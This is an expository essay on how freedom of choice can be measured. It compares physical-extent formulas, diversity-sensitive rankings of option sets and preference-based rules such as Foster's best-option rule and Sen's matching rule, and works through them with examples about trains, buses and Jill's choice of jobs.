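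Measuring freedom by physical extent gives strange results even when nothing of moral importance is involved. Schmidt imagines an astronaut alone in a spaceship who can fly almost anywhere between the Earth and the Moon but can never land or contact anyone. He has vastly more space than anybody on Earth, so he would count as the freest person alive. The philosopher Ronen Shnayderman compares a pool 20 metres long, 3 metres wide and 1.5 metres deep with one that is 20 metres by 20 metres and only 22.5 centimetres deep. Both hold 90 cubic metres, but the second is only deep enough for paddling. He makes the same point about time. An hour in the pool seems to give more freedom than sixty separate minutes spread over two hours, with a minute out of the water after each. A defender of the grid might answer that it should measure the movements a swimmer can make, since deep water allows more kinds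 of stroke. But she would then have to say which differences between movements count, and equal blocks of space were meant to avoid that question.

### Kramer's weights

Kramer agrees with Steiner and Carter that physical extent matters, and in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003) he adds weights for the value of what a person is free to do. In the three-day example, these weights can distinguish the ban on worship from the ban on juggling, which both scored 0.625 without them. If each sequence that includes worship has a weight of 3 and every other sequence has a weight of 1, the 64 sequences have a total weight of 138. The sequences that remain under the ban on worship have a total weight of 66, for a score of 0.48, and those that remain under the ban on juggling have a total weight of 90, for a score of 0.65.

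The weight of 3 is invented, and Carter's main complaint is that any such weight will be. He sees no principled way to decide how many worthless actions make up for one valuable action, or whether value should count for 10 per cent of the result or 60. Schmidt, who also favours weights, replies that Carter settles his own measure by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit, and that others can settle the weights in the same way. This fairly answers the charge that weights are uniquely arbitrary, since giving equal blocks of space equal importance is also a choice. But it offers little help when two people's particular judgements differ, which is when a common measure would be most useful.

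Steiner objects instead that if saving a life has value, taking one must have negative value, since otherwise enough opportunities to kill would outweigh one opportunity to rescue. But with negative weights, a person whose only options were ten bad ones would have less than no freedom. Kramer replies that the value of being able to do something is different from the value of doing it. Jill can be better off for having the power to break a promise, even though breaking it would be wrong, because keeping it is then her own doing. The weight of a bad option can therefore be small without being negative. This reply seems to me to work for most bad actions.

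Sen's criticism of counting also applies to the grid. He asked whether a choice among a nasty, a terrible and an unspeakable life offers as much freedom as a choice among a fine, an excellent and a wonderful one. Carter's defenders can reply that a fine life normally contains many more possible actions, so the grid already ranks it higher. To block this reply, Schmidt imagines a devil who gives each life in hell 3,000 options, all terrible, that match those in heaven in number and size. On the value-free measure, hell and heaven then offer equal freedom. Someone who strictly separates freedom from its value will accept this and say that people in hell have a great deal of freedom that is of no use to them. The example is decisive only for those who already think that freedom and its usefulness are connected.

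Kramer also changed Steiner's formula, because of a case that has nothing to do with weights. Gertrud is exploring a cave when a landslide traps her. She can still walk about and sing, so say she has 10 possible actions, and no other person is preventing her from doing anything. Her score is 10/(10 + 0) = 1, which is perfect freedom. Kramer squares the top of the fraction:

overall freedom = F² / (F + U).

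When nobody prevents any action, the formula gives F, so a person with ten million possible actions scores a million times as high as Gertrud. The table applies both formulas, with illustrative numbers, to the people already described and to a captive from another of Schmidt's cases.

| Person | Free to do | Prevented by others | Steiner's ratio | Kramer's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 12 | 4 | 0.75 | 9 |
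| City-dweller | 90 | 60 | 0.60 | 54 |
| Gertrud in the cave | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Captive tied to a bed | 10 | 90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| The same captive after disabling herself | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 10 |

Kramer's formula reverses the order of the villager and the city-dweller, and Gertrud no longer has the highest score. The last two rows are a problem for both formulas. A sadist has tied the captive to a bed, and she takes a pill that leaves her permanently unable to do anything the ropes were stopping her from doing. Kramer holds that other people make a person unfree only to do what she could otherwise do. The pill therefore turns her 90 prevented actions into things she is merely unable to do, and her score rises tenfold although her position is no better. The slave who gave up the wish to leave was supposed to be a problem only for theories that define freedom by desire, but a similar problem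 arises here for formulas that don't refer to desire.

Schmidt argues that philosophers have been combining two quantities. One is how much a person can do, and by that measure neither Gertrud nor the captive has much freedom, before or after the pill. The other is how much other people have taken from that person. The ratio measures this reasonably well, so Gertrud's perfect score means only that she has no complaint against anyone.

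I find this persuasive, but it won't satisfy anyone who wanted a value-free measure. Schmidt defines the second quantity by comparing what a person can do with what she could do under a better distribution of freedom, and "better" is a moral term. A slave-holder with 120 possible sets of actions, who would have 100 if he released his slaves, scores 1.2. This means he has more than his fair share, and nobody can calculate the score without a view about what is fair.

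### Whether preferences come back in

On the pure negative view, a person's freedom depends partly on things that never happen. A contented prisoner who never tries the door is still unfree to leave her cell if the guard would stop her. *On the Counterfactual Dimension of Negative Liberty* (Kramer 2003) therefore makes each person's freedom depend both on what other people do and on what they are disposed to do.

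But what other people are disposed to do can depend on what a person wants. A father might let his daughter go to a dance as a favour to her cousin, but lock the door if he thought she was longing to go. She is then unfree to go while she longs to, and becomes free if she loses interest. Her freedom can increase because her wishes change, even though the definition of freedom doesn't mention wishes.

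Theorists keep preferences out of the definition of freedom to avoid Isaiah Berlin's problem, that a person could make herself freer by changing what she wants. In *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom*, Dowding and van Hees (2007) argued that a preference-free definition has counterintuitive results of its own, and suggested that a fuller description of the constraints that make a person unfree might avoid them. Their opponents took the central claim to be that even the pure negative view must let a person's preferences in themselves help determine her freedom.

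Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences can Affect One's Freedom*, denied this by separating direct from indirect dependence on preferences. They consider direct dependence unacceptable, and indirect dependence unavoidable and harmless. The daughter's case seems to be indirect, because her wishes affect her freedom only through her father's reaction to them. If he reacted to the colour of her dress instead, nobody would conclude that dress is part of the definition of freedom. By contrast, the slave who merely stops wanting to leave is no freer than before, because his master would still stop him.

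The reply looks right to me about the definition of freedom, but it doesn't settle how to measure freedom, which was what Dowding and van Hees cared about. In their rejoinder, *Counterfactual success again*, Dowding and van Hees (2008) describe the aim of their series of articles as a way of measuring the relative freedom of groups within a society and of whole societies. Suppose a government arrests anyone who attends an opposition meeting out of conviction but ignores people who go out of curiosity. Citizens with no political convictions then have more freedom than dissidents, and the government can raise the country's total by persuading the dissidents to stop caring. Carter and Kramer can truthfully say that nobody's preferences entered the definition, but an index built on it would still rise as the convictions disappeared.

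## Counting only options that differ

Carter hoped that a grid of space and time would make near-duplicate options count for less without any special rule. Several economists instead build the differences between options into the measure. Most of them, like Carter, try not to rely on the chooser's preferences.

Suppose one traveller can take a blue train or a red train, and another can take a blue train or a red bus. The second traveller seems to have more choice, but the counting axioms make the two menus equal in two steps:

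1. {red train} ~ {red bus} by the no-choice axiom.
2. Adding blue train to both gives {blue train, red train} ~ {blue train, red bus} by independence.

As with the red and blue cars, the problem is independence, which does not allow the blue train to add less freedom when the other option is a red train than when it is a bus. Anyone who keeps the no-choice axiom and ranks the second traveller as freer therefore needs a replacement for independence.

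### Groups of similar options

Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, start from a similarity relation, which specifies for each pair of options whether they are too alike to count as two. As Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) explain in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, the rule divides each menu into the fewest possible groups such that all the options in a group are similar to one another. The menu that needs more groups ranks higher.

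If the two trains are similar and the bus is similar to neither, {blue train, red train} needs one group and {blue train, red bus} needs two. Adding the red train to the second menu does not increase the number of groups. If no two options are similar, each option forms its own group and the rule is the same as the counting rule.

The rule uses the fewest possible groups because similarity can form chains. Suppose two buses on the same route are similar if they leave no more than ten minutes apart. The 8:00 is then similar to the 8:10, and the 8:10 to the 8:20, but the 8:00 is not similar to the 8:20. The 8:10 can be grouped with either of the others, and there are two groups either way. Nehring and Puppe remark in their handbook chapter *Diversity* that almost every interesting similarity relation contains chains like this.

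Pattanaik and Xu derived the rule from three conditions:

- The no-choice axiom holds.
- If all the options on a menu are similar, adding another that is similar to all of them leaves freedom unchanged. Adding one that is dissimilar to at least one of them increases it.
- Suppose A ≽ B, and C and D are two sets of options, each made up of similar options. If C shares nothing with A, D shares nothing with B, and adding C to A increases the number of groups that A needs, then A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ D. If A ≻ B, then A ∪ C ≻ B ∪ D.

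The third condition serves the same purpose as independence, but only where the added options bring something new. It also refers to the number of groups, the quantity the theorem is supposed to justify. The derivation therefore gives the rule less support than the 1990 theorem gave to counting, since none of that theorem's axioms mentions the number of options. Lahiri's *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2001) derived the same rule from another set of three conditions, which keeps the no-choice axiom and states the other two in terms of the similarity relation.

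A more practical difficulty is that similarity comes in degrees. With the ten-minute threshold, six buses that leave every ten minutes need three groups, while six that leave every eleven minutes need six, so one extra minute between buses doubles the score. The rule also gives {8:00, 8:11} the same score as {8:00, 20:00}. Johan Gustafsson makes this kind of objection in *Freedom of Choice and Expected Compromise* (2010), arguing that a yes-or-no relation is too coarse to measure freedom of choice.

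### Measuring how far apart options are

An obvious improvement is to record how different the options are. Klemisch-Ahlert represents options as points in a space of characteristics, such as speed and price, and compares menus by their range, which is the region containing their points and everything between them. Adding a second train almost identical to the first barely extends the range, but adding a bus may extend it a lot.

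A menu's range does not depend on which options lie inside it. If departure time is the only characteristic, {8:00, 20:00} has the same range as an hourly service between those times, but a traveller who wants to leave at 14:00 would not think the menus equal. Klemisch-Ahlert also considers how to settle conflicts between range and the number of options, so she evidently didn't think range alone was enough.

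Other writers compare menus by the distance between their two most different options. Rosenbaum proposed this for freedom of choice in 2000, and Bervoets and Gravel later derived a version of it from axioms. It requires only ranking pairs of options by how different they are, without measuring the differences. But it also ranks the hourly service equal to one that runs only at 8:00 and 20:00. Nehring and Puppe object that it cannot weigh the number of differences against their size.

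Averaging the distances would be worse. The average distance in {8:00, 20:00} is twelve hours. Adding a bus at 8:10 lowers it to eight, because the new bus is so close to the 8:00. By this measure, the extra bus would reduce the traveller's freedom. An average measures how mixed a collection is, which can fall as the collection grows. A measure of freedom should presumably not fall just because someone gains an option.

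The economist Martin Weitzman suggested in 1992 that each new option should add its distance from the nearest option already present. This works well for the trains and the bus, but the total can depend on the order in which options are added. If we start with the 8:00 train, adding the 8:10 and then the 8:20 gives 10 + 10 = 20, while adding the 8:20 first gives 20 + 10 = 30. The order makes no difference only if the two greatest distances among any three options are equal, as they are for species in an evolutionary tree but not for departure times.

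Bossert and colleagues describe a procedure that fixes the order. At each step, it finds the option closest to the others, records that option's distance from its nearest neighbour, and removes it, until one option remains. The score is the sum of the recorded distances. With buses at 8:00, 8:10 and 8:20, the 8:10 is removed first and adds 10, and the remaining pair adds 20, so the score is 30. The menu {8:00, 8:30} also scores 30, and one of the conditions from which they derive the rule requires this tie. They also show that their procedure gives the same results as a more complicated formula of Weitzman's.

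The procedure can weigh the number of options against the distances between them, but only if "twice as different" has a meaning. It does for differences in minutes, but it is unclear what would make a bus twice as different from a train as a tram is. The procedure also has an odd property, which Nehring and Puppe point out in Weitzman's formula. An option can add more to a menu's score than it adds to the score of a smaller menu contained in it. Adding the 8:00 bus to {8:10} raises the score from 0 to 10, while adding it to {8:10, 8:20} raises the score from 10 to 30. It adds twice as much in the second case, although the traveller already has the 8:20 bus as well as the 8:10.

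### Why distances lead to contradictions

These problems may extend beyond particular formulas. Van Hees looked for a freedom ranking that ignores preferences but is sensitive to diversity. He found that the result depends crucially on how one measures the distance between an option and a menu. For each of the several measures he tried, no ranking could meet all the conditions he imposed.

A small example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose that buses leave at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes past eight, and that the distance between a bus and a menu is the gap between that bus and the nearest one on the menu. Assume the no-choice axiom and van Hees's replacement for independence, under which adding the same option to two menus that offer equal freedom adds more to the menu that is further from the option. Assume also that the menus stay equal if the option is equally far from both.

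1. {0} ~ {20}, and bus 10 is ten minutes from each, so {0, 10} ~ {10, 20}. Bus 5 is five minutes from the nearest bus on each of these menus, so {0, 5, 10} ~ {5, 10, 20}.
2. By the same reasoning, {0, 5} ~ {5, 10} ~ {10, 15} ~ {15, 20}. Bus 10 is five minutes from both {0, 5} and {15, 20}, so {0, 5, 10} ~ {10, 15, 20}.
3. Bus 20 is ten minutes from {5, 10} but only five from {10, 15}, so {5, 10, 20} ≻ {10, 15, 20}.

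Steps 1 and 2 together rank {5, 10, 20} and {10, 15, 20} equally, but step 3 ranks them unequally, so no transitive ranking can satisfy the assumptions.

The problem is visible in step 1, where bus 5 leaves between the two buses on {0, 10} but before both buses on {10, 20}. It fills a gap on one menu and extends the other, yet the distance to the nearest bus is five minutes in both cases. Other distances lose other information. The distance to the furthest bus, for example, ignores a near-duplicate already on the menu. Diversity-sensitive rankings are possible, since Pattanaik and Xu's group count is one, but these examples suggest that a single distance between an option and a menu carries too little information to replace independence.

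### Adding up attributes

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from what options have in common. They developed their method for questions about biodiversity, such as which species a modern Noah should save, but it applies to menus too. Give every relevant attribute a weight of zero or more. The value of a menu S is

v(S) = the sum of the weights of all attributes that at least one option in S has.

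Each attribute counts only once, however many options have it. If rail and road are the only attributes and each has a weight of 1, a set of two trains scores 1 and a set of one train and one bus scores 2. The table adds colour, first with the same weight as the type of transport and then with a weight of 0.1 for each colour.

| Menu | Rail and road only | Colours weigh 1 each | Colours weigh 0.1 each |
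|---|---|---|---|
| Blue train | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Blue train, red train | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Blue train, blue bus | 2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Blue train, red bus | 2 | 4 | 2.2 |

If colour is weighted as heavily as the difference between rail and road, a second train in a different colour adds as much freedom of choice as a bus in the first train's colour. The method can therefore be open to the same complaint as simple counting, depending on which attributes are included and how they are weighted, and the formula cannot supply these judgements.

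If every attribute belongs to only one option, the attribute rule reduces to Klemisch-Ahlert's weighted rankings, which include the counting rule. Unlike those rankings, the attribute rule can handle near-duplicates when options share attributes, because the red train adds less to a menu that already includes a blue train. An option never adds more to a larger menu than to a smaller menu inside it, so the anomaly with the 8:00 bus cannot occur.

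This method can require a lot of information. An attribute could belong to any combination of options, so n options allow up to 2ⁿ − 1 separate weights, which is 7 for three options and 1,023 for ten. Asking only how different each pair is would be much easier, requiring 45 comparisons for ten options. But Nehring and Puppe show by example that pairwise differences can miss something important. Their example uses strings of zeros and ones, which translate into these journeys.

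| Journey | Time | Vehicle | Route | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Bus | Direct | Low |
| 2 | Day | Bus | With changes | High |
| 3 | Night | Bus | With changes | Low |
| 4 | Day | Train | With changes | Low |
| 5 | Night | Bus | Direct | High |

One menu has journeys 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has journeys 1, 2, 3 and 5. On each menu, any two journeys differ in exactly two respects, so every measure based only on pairwise differences must rank the menus equally. But the first menu offers both alternatives in all four respects, while the second has no train. If each of the eight attributes has a weight of 1, the first menu scores 8 and the second 7.

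Nehring and Puppe also prove that, under a mild technical condition, pairwise differences are enough if and only if the possible attributes form no loops. A loop is a ring of three or more options in which each neighbouring pair shares an attribute that no other option in the ring has. The coloured vehicles form one because the blue train and red train share rail, the red train and red bus share red, the red bus and blue bus share road, and the blue bus and blue train share blue. Biological classes form no loops because they nest inside one another, as mammals do inside vertebrates. Jill's occupations probably form loops, since two jobs can share a workplace, a skill or a type of client in any combination.

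### Expected compromise

Gustafsson asks how well a menu would serve someone who might want anything. Imagine drawing an option at random from X, the set of all possible options, whether or not it is on the menu. The traveller then has to settle for the most similar option she does have. The distance between the two is her compromise, and its average over all the options in X is the expected compromise:

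expected compromise of A = the sum, over every x in X, of p(x) × d(x, A),

where p(x) is the chance of drawing x and d(x, A) is the distance from x to the most similar option in A. The menu with the smaller expected compromise gives more freedom of choice.

Suppose X contains a blue train, a red train, a blue bus and a red bus, all equally likely. Let a difference in colour count as 1, a difference in vehicle as 10, and both together as 11. If only the blue train is available, the expected compromise is (0 + 1 + 10 + 11)/4 = 5.5. Adding the red train lowers it to 5, while adding the red bus lowers it to 0.5. The size of the reduction reflects how different the new option is, which could not be shown with the yes-or-no relation.

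The measure also accounts for gaps between options. If X contains thirteen hourly buses from 8:00 to 20:00, the menu {8:00, 20:00} has an expected compromise of 36/13, or about 2.8 hours. Adding a 14:00 bus halves the expected compromise without changing the range or the greatest distance between options on the menu.

However, the measure can rank a menu with no choice above one with a choice. With the same thirteen buses, a traveller whose only bus leaves at 14:00 has an expected compromise of about 3.2 hours, while a traveller who can choose between 8:00 and 9:00 has an expected compromise of about 5.1 hours. The 14:00 bus is closer, on average, to whatever time a traveller might want. That is a reason to prefer it, but someone who accepts the no-choice axiom will deny that it gives any freedom of choice. The measure seems to track how well a menu would suit an unknown person, which isn't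 the same as how much choice that person has.

The result also depends on how one lists the possible options. Suppose X contains one train and one bus that are 10 apart. A menu with only the train and a menu with only the bus both score 5. Now replace the train in X with ten trains that differ only in colour, each 1 apart from the others and 10 from the bus. A menu with one train scores 19/11, or about 1.7, while the menu with only the bus scores 100/11, or about 9.1. Near-duplicates no longer distort the score through the menu, but they do distort it through X, the list against which menus are scored. Giving the options unequal chances could correct for this, but someone would have to decide that the ten trains should share one chance.

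None of these measures needs a preference ordering, but all except the counting rule need more information than the number of options. For ten options, someone would have to supply the following.

| Measure | Information for ten options |
|---|---|
| Counting rule | The number of options |
| Fewest similar groups | 45 yes-or-no judgements |
| Range | Each option's position on every relevant characteristic |
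| Greatest distance | A ranking of the 45 pairs by how different they are |
| Sum of recorded distances | 45 numerical distances |
| Attributes | Up to 1,023 weights |
| Expected compromise | Distances to all possible options, including those not on the menu, and the chance of each |

The attribute rule needs far fewer weights if only a few attributes matter. If the attributes are rail, road, red and blue, it needs four weights, however many vehicles are on the menu.

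### Joining diversity with value

A menu can be very diverse and still contain nothing that anyone would want. Gustafsson offers a second version of his measure that takes the values of the possible options into account. Peragine and Romero-Medina (2001), in *On Preference, Freedom and Diversity*, had already proposed a framework that uses both the diversity of the options and the chooser's preferences. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, credit only Gaertner and Xu with earlier measures of this kind. They criticize those measures because adding an option that matters to a person does not always increase her score.

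Their own measure represents each option by its scores on several dimensions of well-being, such as nourishment and mobility. An option covers every combination of scores that is no better than it on any dimension. With two dimensions, the option (10, 3) covers a rectangle of area 30. Adding the similar option (9, 3.2) covers a further 1.8, while adding the different option (3, 10) covers a further 21. An option that is worse than an existing one in every respect adds nothing, so by this measure someone who can walk to work gains no freedom from being able to hop there on one leg.

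Instead of simply measuring the area, Fayard and colleagues weight each point in it. A function v gives the value of the point to the person, and a second function φ converts this value into a weight. The score of the menu is the total weight over the whole region:

score of A = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, taken over the region that A covers.

If φ is constant, the score is proportional to area. If φ rises steeply, the best points contribute most of the score, which brings the measure closer to the best-option rule. If φ rises slowly, poorer points count for relatively more, and a menu with a broad spread scores higher.

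In a comparison of three menus, an option's value is the sum of its two scores. The first menu has only the option (10, 3). The second has eight options, from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each worth 9. The third has two options, (2, 10) and (5, 5).

| Rule | One option | Eight options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best option | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| φ = √v | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| φ = v | 195 | 204 | 210 |
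| φ = v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 |

The menu of eight ranks first when φ is the square root, the menu of two when φ = v, and the menu with no choice when φ is the square. These rankings reflect an attitude to freedom that the analyst has put into φ, and Fayard and colleagues leave finding out a person's φ to future work.

Their approach to diversity also leaves out differences that don't make one option better than another. A higher score on a dimension must always be better, so neither colour nor the difference between rail and road can be a dimension. If engineering and teaching would give Jill the same scores for income, health and standing, they occupy the same point, and losing one would not reduce her measured freedom. Adding a dimension for how much she enjoys the work would separate them only if she enjoys one more than the other.

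## Judging a set by the chooser's own preferences

Most of the rules described so far ignore what the chooser wants. Foster illustrates this with an example based on *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, Sen's (1990) reply to Pattanaik and Xu. One menu has a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another has a bad, an awful and a dismal one. The counting rule ranks the two menus equally, as it did the nasty and the fine lives, and Sen thought a measure with this result must have gone wrong.

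The tie comes from the no-choice axiom, which ranks having only the wonderful option equal to having only the dismal one. Economists who side with Sen need another way to rank one-option menus, and the obvious one is to use the chooser's own preferences.

### The best-option rule

Foster replaces the no-choice axiom with the extension axiom, which says that {a} offers at least as much freedom as {b} exactly when the chooser likes a at least as much as b. Under this axiom, if Jill prefers engineering to nursing, she has more freedom when engineering is her only option than when nursing is.

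He then proves that the best-option rule is the only freedom ranking that satisfies extension, weak monotonicity, one-way independence and a fourth axiom, composition. Under composition, if a single option a gives at least as much freedom as a menu B and at least as much as a single option d, then a gives at least as much freedom as B with d added. In symbols, if {a} ≽ B and {a} ≽ {d}, then {a} ≽ B ∪ {d}.

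The proof is short. Suppose Jill likes engineering best, then teaching, then nursing.

1. By extension, {engineer} gives at least as much freedom as {engineer}, {teacher} or {nurse}.
2. By composition, {engineer} ≽ {engineer, teacher}. Applying composition again gives {engineer} ≽ {engineer, teacher, nurse}.
3. Weak monotonicity, which one-way independence extends to larger menus, gives {engineer, teacher, nurse} ≽ {engineer}. The two menus therefore give equal freedom.

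In the same way, every menu ties with the menu that has only its best option, and extension ranks those one-option menus.

The theorem depends mainly on composition, which the counting rule violates. When Jill counts, {engineer} ties with {teacher} and with {nurse}, but {teacher, nurse} gives more freedom than {engineer}. Composition doesn't allow two lesser options together to give more freedom than one better option. Foster finds composition natural when the quality of options matters most, but the two sides disagree about whether it does. The theorem shows what a supporter of the best-option rule has to accept, but it gives an opponent little reason to change sides.

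### What the rule leaves out

Foster also gives the rule a numerical form, in which a menu's score is the number of options in X that its best option beats or ties. If engineering is the only job open to Jill, her menu scores 3, because engineering ties with itself and beats the other two. She would get the same score with all three jobs open. Foster describes teaching and nursing as "effectively" on her menu, since she already has something she likes at least as much.

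On this measure, a society that assigned everyone their favourite job and closed all the others to them would score as high as one that left every job open. Foster gives the economist's defence that Jill can take only one job, so it is natural to value her set of jobs at what that job is worth to her. But Sen separates what the set is worth from how much freedom it gives, and this defence concerns only its worth.

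Barberà and colleagues show how the two questions come apart with only two options, where the chooser prefers x to y:

- If she cares only about what she ends up with, {x, y} ~ {x} ≻ {y}.
- If she cares about that and also about having a choice, {x, y} ≻ {x} ≻ {y}.
- If the aim is to rank menus only by freedom of choice, {x, y} ≻ {x} ~ {y}.

The best-option rule gives the first ranking, which is good evidence that it measures welfare. The counting rule gives the third. Anyone who agrees with Sen about the wonderful and dismal menus, and thinks Jill loses some freedom when teaching and nursing disappear, will want the second.

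### Combining quality and number

Several rules produce the second ranking. In *Ranking opportunity sets* (1994), Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu derived four of them from axioms. Three use only the quality of a menu's best option and the number of options:

- Quality first: the menu with the better best option ranks higher, and number breaks ties.
- Number first: the menu with more options ranks higher, and quality breaks ties.
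- Both required: A ≽ B only if A does at least as well as B on quality and on number.

The fourth, called leximax, compares the best options on the two menus, then the second-best options, and so on until it finds a difference. If one menu runs out of options first, the other ranks higher.

Under the matching rule Sen proposed in 1991, A ≽ B if each option on B can be paired with its own option on A that the chooser likes at least as much. In the table, x is engineering, y is teaching and z is nursing, and Jill prefers x to y and y to z. Each cell shows how the first menu's freedom compares with the second's.

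| Rule | {x} against {y, z} | {x} against {y} | {x, z} against {x} | {x, y} against {x, z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Less | Equal | More | Equal |
| Best option | More | More | Equal | Equal |
| Quality first | More | More | More | Equal |
| Number first | Less | More | More | Equal |
| Both required | Unranked | More | More | Equal |
| Sen's matching | Unranked | More | More | More |
| Leximax | More | More | More | More |

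The rules disagree most in the first column. Engineering is better than either of the other jobs, but {y, z} has more options. Sen's matching rule leaves the pair unranked because engineering can be matched with only one of the other two jobs, and neither of them is as good as engineering. This is the only one of the twenty-one pairs of menus that Sen's rule and the both-required rule fail to rank, whereas inclusion left nine unranked. With five options in strict order of preference, Foster finds that the both-required rule leaves about 10 per cent of comparisons unranked and Sen's rule about 15 per cent.

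The third column depends on how "more freedom" is defined. Sen's rule ranks {x, z} above {x} if the term means that the matching works in one direction only. Foster notes that Sen later counted a larger menu as giving strictly more freedom only if it is better at every position, including the best option. On that definition, adding nursing to engineering does not give Jill strictly more freedom, so Sen moved back towards the best-option rule.

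All the rules except counting rank the wonderful menu above the dismal one, as Sen wanted. But this test is easy because both menus have three options. If the dismal menu gains a fourth dismal option, the number-first rule ranks it above the wonderful one. The both-required rule and Sen's own matching rule leave the two menus unranked, because the fourth dismal option has no counterpart in the wonderful menu. Only the best-option rule, quality first and leximax still rank the wonderful menu higher, and they give number almost no influence. Under the quality-first rule, a menu containing only one job ranks above a menu of twenty others if Jill likes that job even very slightly more than any of them.

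One compromise would be to average a menu's quality score and its number of options, but this can violate one-way independence. Foster imagines one menu with a quality score of 7 and three options, and another with a quality score of 5 and four options. Their averages are 5 and 4.5. If both menus gain the same new option, with a quality score of 8, the averages become 6 and 6.5, and the order reverses.

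Another approach is to rank by inclusion where possible and use preferences for the remaining pairs. Suppose clerking is a fourth job and Jill still likes engineering best. Then {engineer, teacher} ties with both {engineer, nurse, clerk} and {engineer, nurse}, because all three sets include engineering and {engineer, teacher} neither contains nor is contained in either of the others. But {engineer, nurse, clerk} contains {engineer, nurse} and so gives more freedom, which means the ranking is not transitive. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* contains a fairly general result of this kind about Sen's suggestion that preferences should supplement a criterion of freedom. The combined ranking is transitive only if the person's preferences already agree with that criterion, though its strict rankings never conflict with one another.

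Foster's deeper complaint is that the combined rules look ad hoc unless someone explains why an option matters to Jill when she is certain not to choose it. The 1994 paper partly avoids this complaint because it presents its rules as rankings of a person's well-being, with utility and freedom as two ingredients, so it makes sense for a better job to raise the score. If the same rules are read as rankings of freedom, they imply that getting a better job makes a person freer, which defenders of counting deny.

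### Counting essential options

Puppe and Xu (2010), in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, look for a rule that does not fix in advance how much preferences matter. They call an option essential on a menu if removing it would reduce the freedom that the menu gives. To compare two menus, they pool the options, find out which are essential on the pooled menu, and see which of the two menus has more of these. If E(S) is the set of essential options on menu S, the rule is

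A ≽ B exactly when |E(A ∪ B) ∩ A| ≥ |E(A ∪ B) ∩ B|.

If every option is always essential, this is the counting rule. If only the chooser's favourite is essential and her preferences have no ties, it is the best-option rule.

Puppe and Xu keep a weaker version of the no-choice axiom. Two one-option menus offer equal freedom if both options are essential on a menu containing just those two. On Sen's view, a dismal option adds nothing to a menu with a wonderful one, so the axiom no longer implies the tie he objected to. Puppe and Xu also require that an essential option remain essential when other options are removed from the menu. This seems reasonable, since an option that adds nothing to a short menu should not start to matter when the menu gets longer.

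The rule's main defect is that it can rank menus in a circle. Suppose the jobs of clerk, porter and driver add something to Jill's menu only if she can't be an engineer, while teacher and nurse always add something.

- {clerk, porter, driver} against {teacher, nurse}: all five jobs are essential, so the first menu wins by 3 to 2.
- {teacher, nurse} against {engineer}: all three are essential, so the first menu wins by 2 to 1.
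- {engineer} against {clerk, porter, driver}: only engineering is essential, so the first menu wins by 1 to 0.

Each menu therefore gives more freedom than the next, and the last gives more than the first. The ranking is circular because clerking counts in the first comparison but not in the third, where the pooled menu includes engineering.

Puppe and Xu prove that the rule is transitive only if there is a single ordering, with ties allowed, whose top-ranked options on any menu are the essential ones. No ordering fits the example, because clerking would have to tie with teaching, and teaching with engineering, yet clerking would have to rank below engineering.

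The transitive version of the rule therefore counts only the options that tie for best on the pooled menu. If Jill ranks engineering and teaching as tied for best, {engineer, teacher} gives her more freedom than {engineer}. Adding nursing, which she likes less, gives her no more freedom. This is a small improvement on the best-option rule, since the number of options matters only among ties. Puppe and Xu say the result has an "impossibility flavor" and suggest that a ranking of freedom needs more information than which options are essential. They also point out that the ordering need not be the person's own preferences, though if it is, the rule faces a further objection.

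### Wanting less

The best-option rule also faces Berlin's problem of the contented slave. Suppose one menu offers staying and leaving, while another offers only staying. As long as the slave wants to leave, the rule ranks the first menu higher. If he comes to prefer staying, the rule ranks the menus equally, which implies that being unable to leave does not reduce his freedom. Stoics and Buddhists have taught that freeing oneself from desires is a kind of liberation. Carter replies that liberals would not want to call this freedom, because doing so risks hiding serious forms of oppression.

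*Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella 2023) gives a less extreme case. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, and both careers are open to him. A new government then bans every university that teaches medicine. Bob gets used to the idea and comes to prefer farming. His preferences are now adaptive in Costella's sense, because losing his favourite option led him to rank it strictly below the best remaining one.

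Costella applies the Puppe–Xu rule to two sets, C₁ = {doctor, farmer} and C₂ = {farmer}, and treats an option as essential if Bob likes it best of the options in the two sets combined.

| Bob's preferences | Essential option | Essential options on C₁ | Essential options on C₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adapting | Doctor | 1 | 0 | C₁ gives more freedom |
| After adapting | Farmer | 1 | 1 | Equal freedom |

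Each menu is the same in both rows, but Bob erases the loss of freedom that the ban caused when he gives up his ambition. Costella and most political philosophers think that giving up an ambition should not change how the two menus rank.

The problem affects rules on which an option adds freedom only if the chooser likes it at least as much as the best option already on the menu. Sen's matching rule, leximax and the three rules that combine quality with number avoid it in Bob's case, because they always rank a menu above any smaller menu it contains. But some of them face the same problem if the story changes slightly. Suppose the government closes medicine and opens a clerking job at the same time, so that Bob's new menu is {farmer, clerk}. At first he prefers medicine to farming and farming to clerking, and Sen's rule ranks the old menu higher. Then he turns so strongly against medicine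 that he would rather be a clerk than a doctor. Sen's rule now matches farming with farming and clerking with medicine, and ranks the new menu higher, so the government has apparently made Bob freer.

### An appeal to deeper values

Several economists respond by replacing Bob's actual preferences with those he could reasonably hold. Most versions of this approach require someone to decide which preferences are reasonable. Constanze Binder's 2019 version tries to derive this from Bob's own values.

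According to Costella, Binder starts with a person's identities or deeper values, each of which gives a ranking of the options. One option ranks above another overall only if it is at least as high in every one of these rankings. This usually leaves some pairs unranked, and a reasonable preference is any transitive ordering that fills in the gaps.

Suppose Bob cares about treating the sick and about living on the land. The first value favours medicine and the second favours farming, so his values don't rank the two careers. One reasonable preference ordering puts medicine first, and another puts farming first. If an option is essential whenever some reasonable ordering puts it first, both careers are essential. C₁ then has two essential options and C₂ has one, whatever Bob now says he would rather do.

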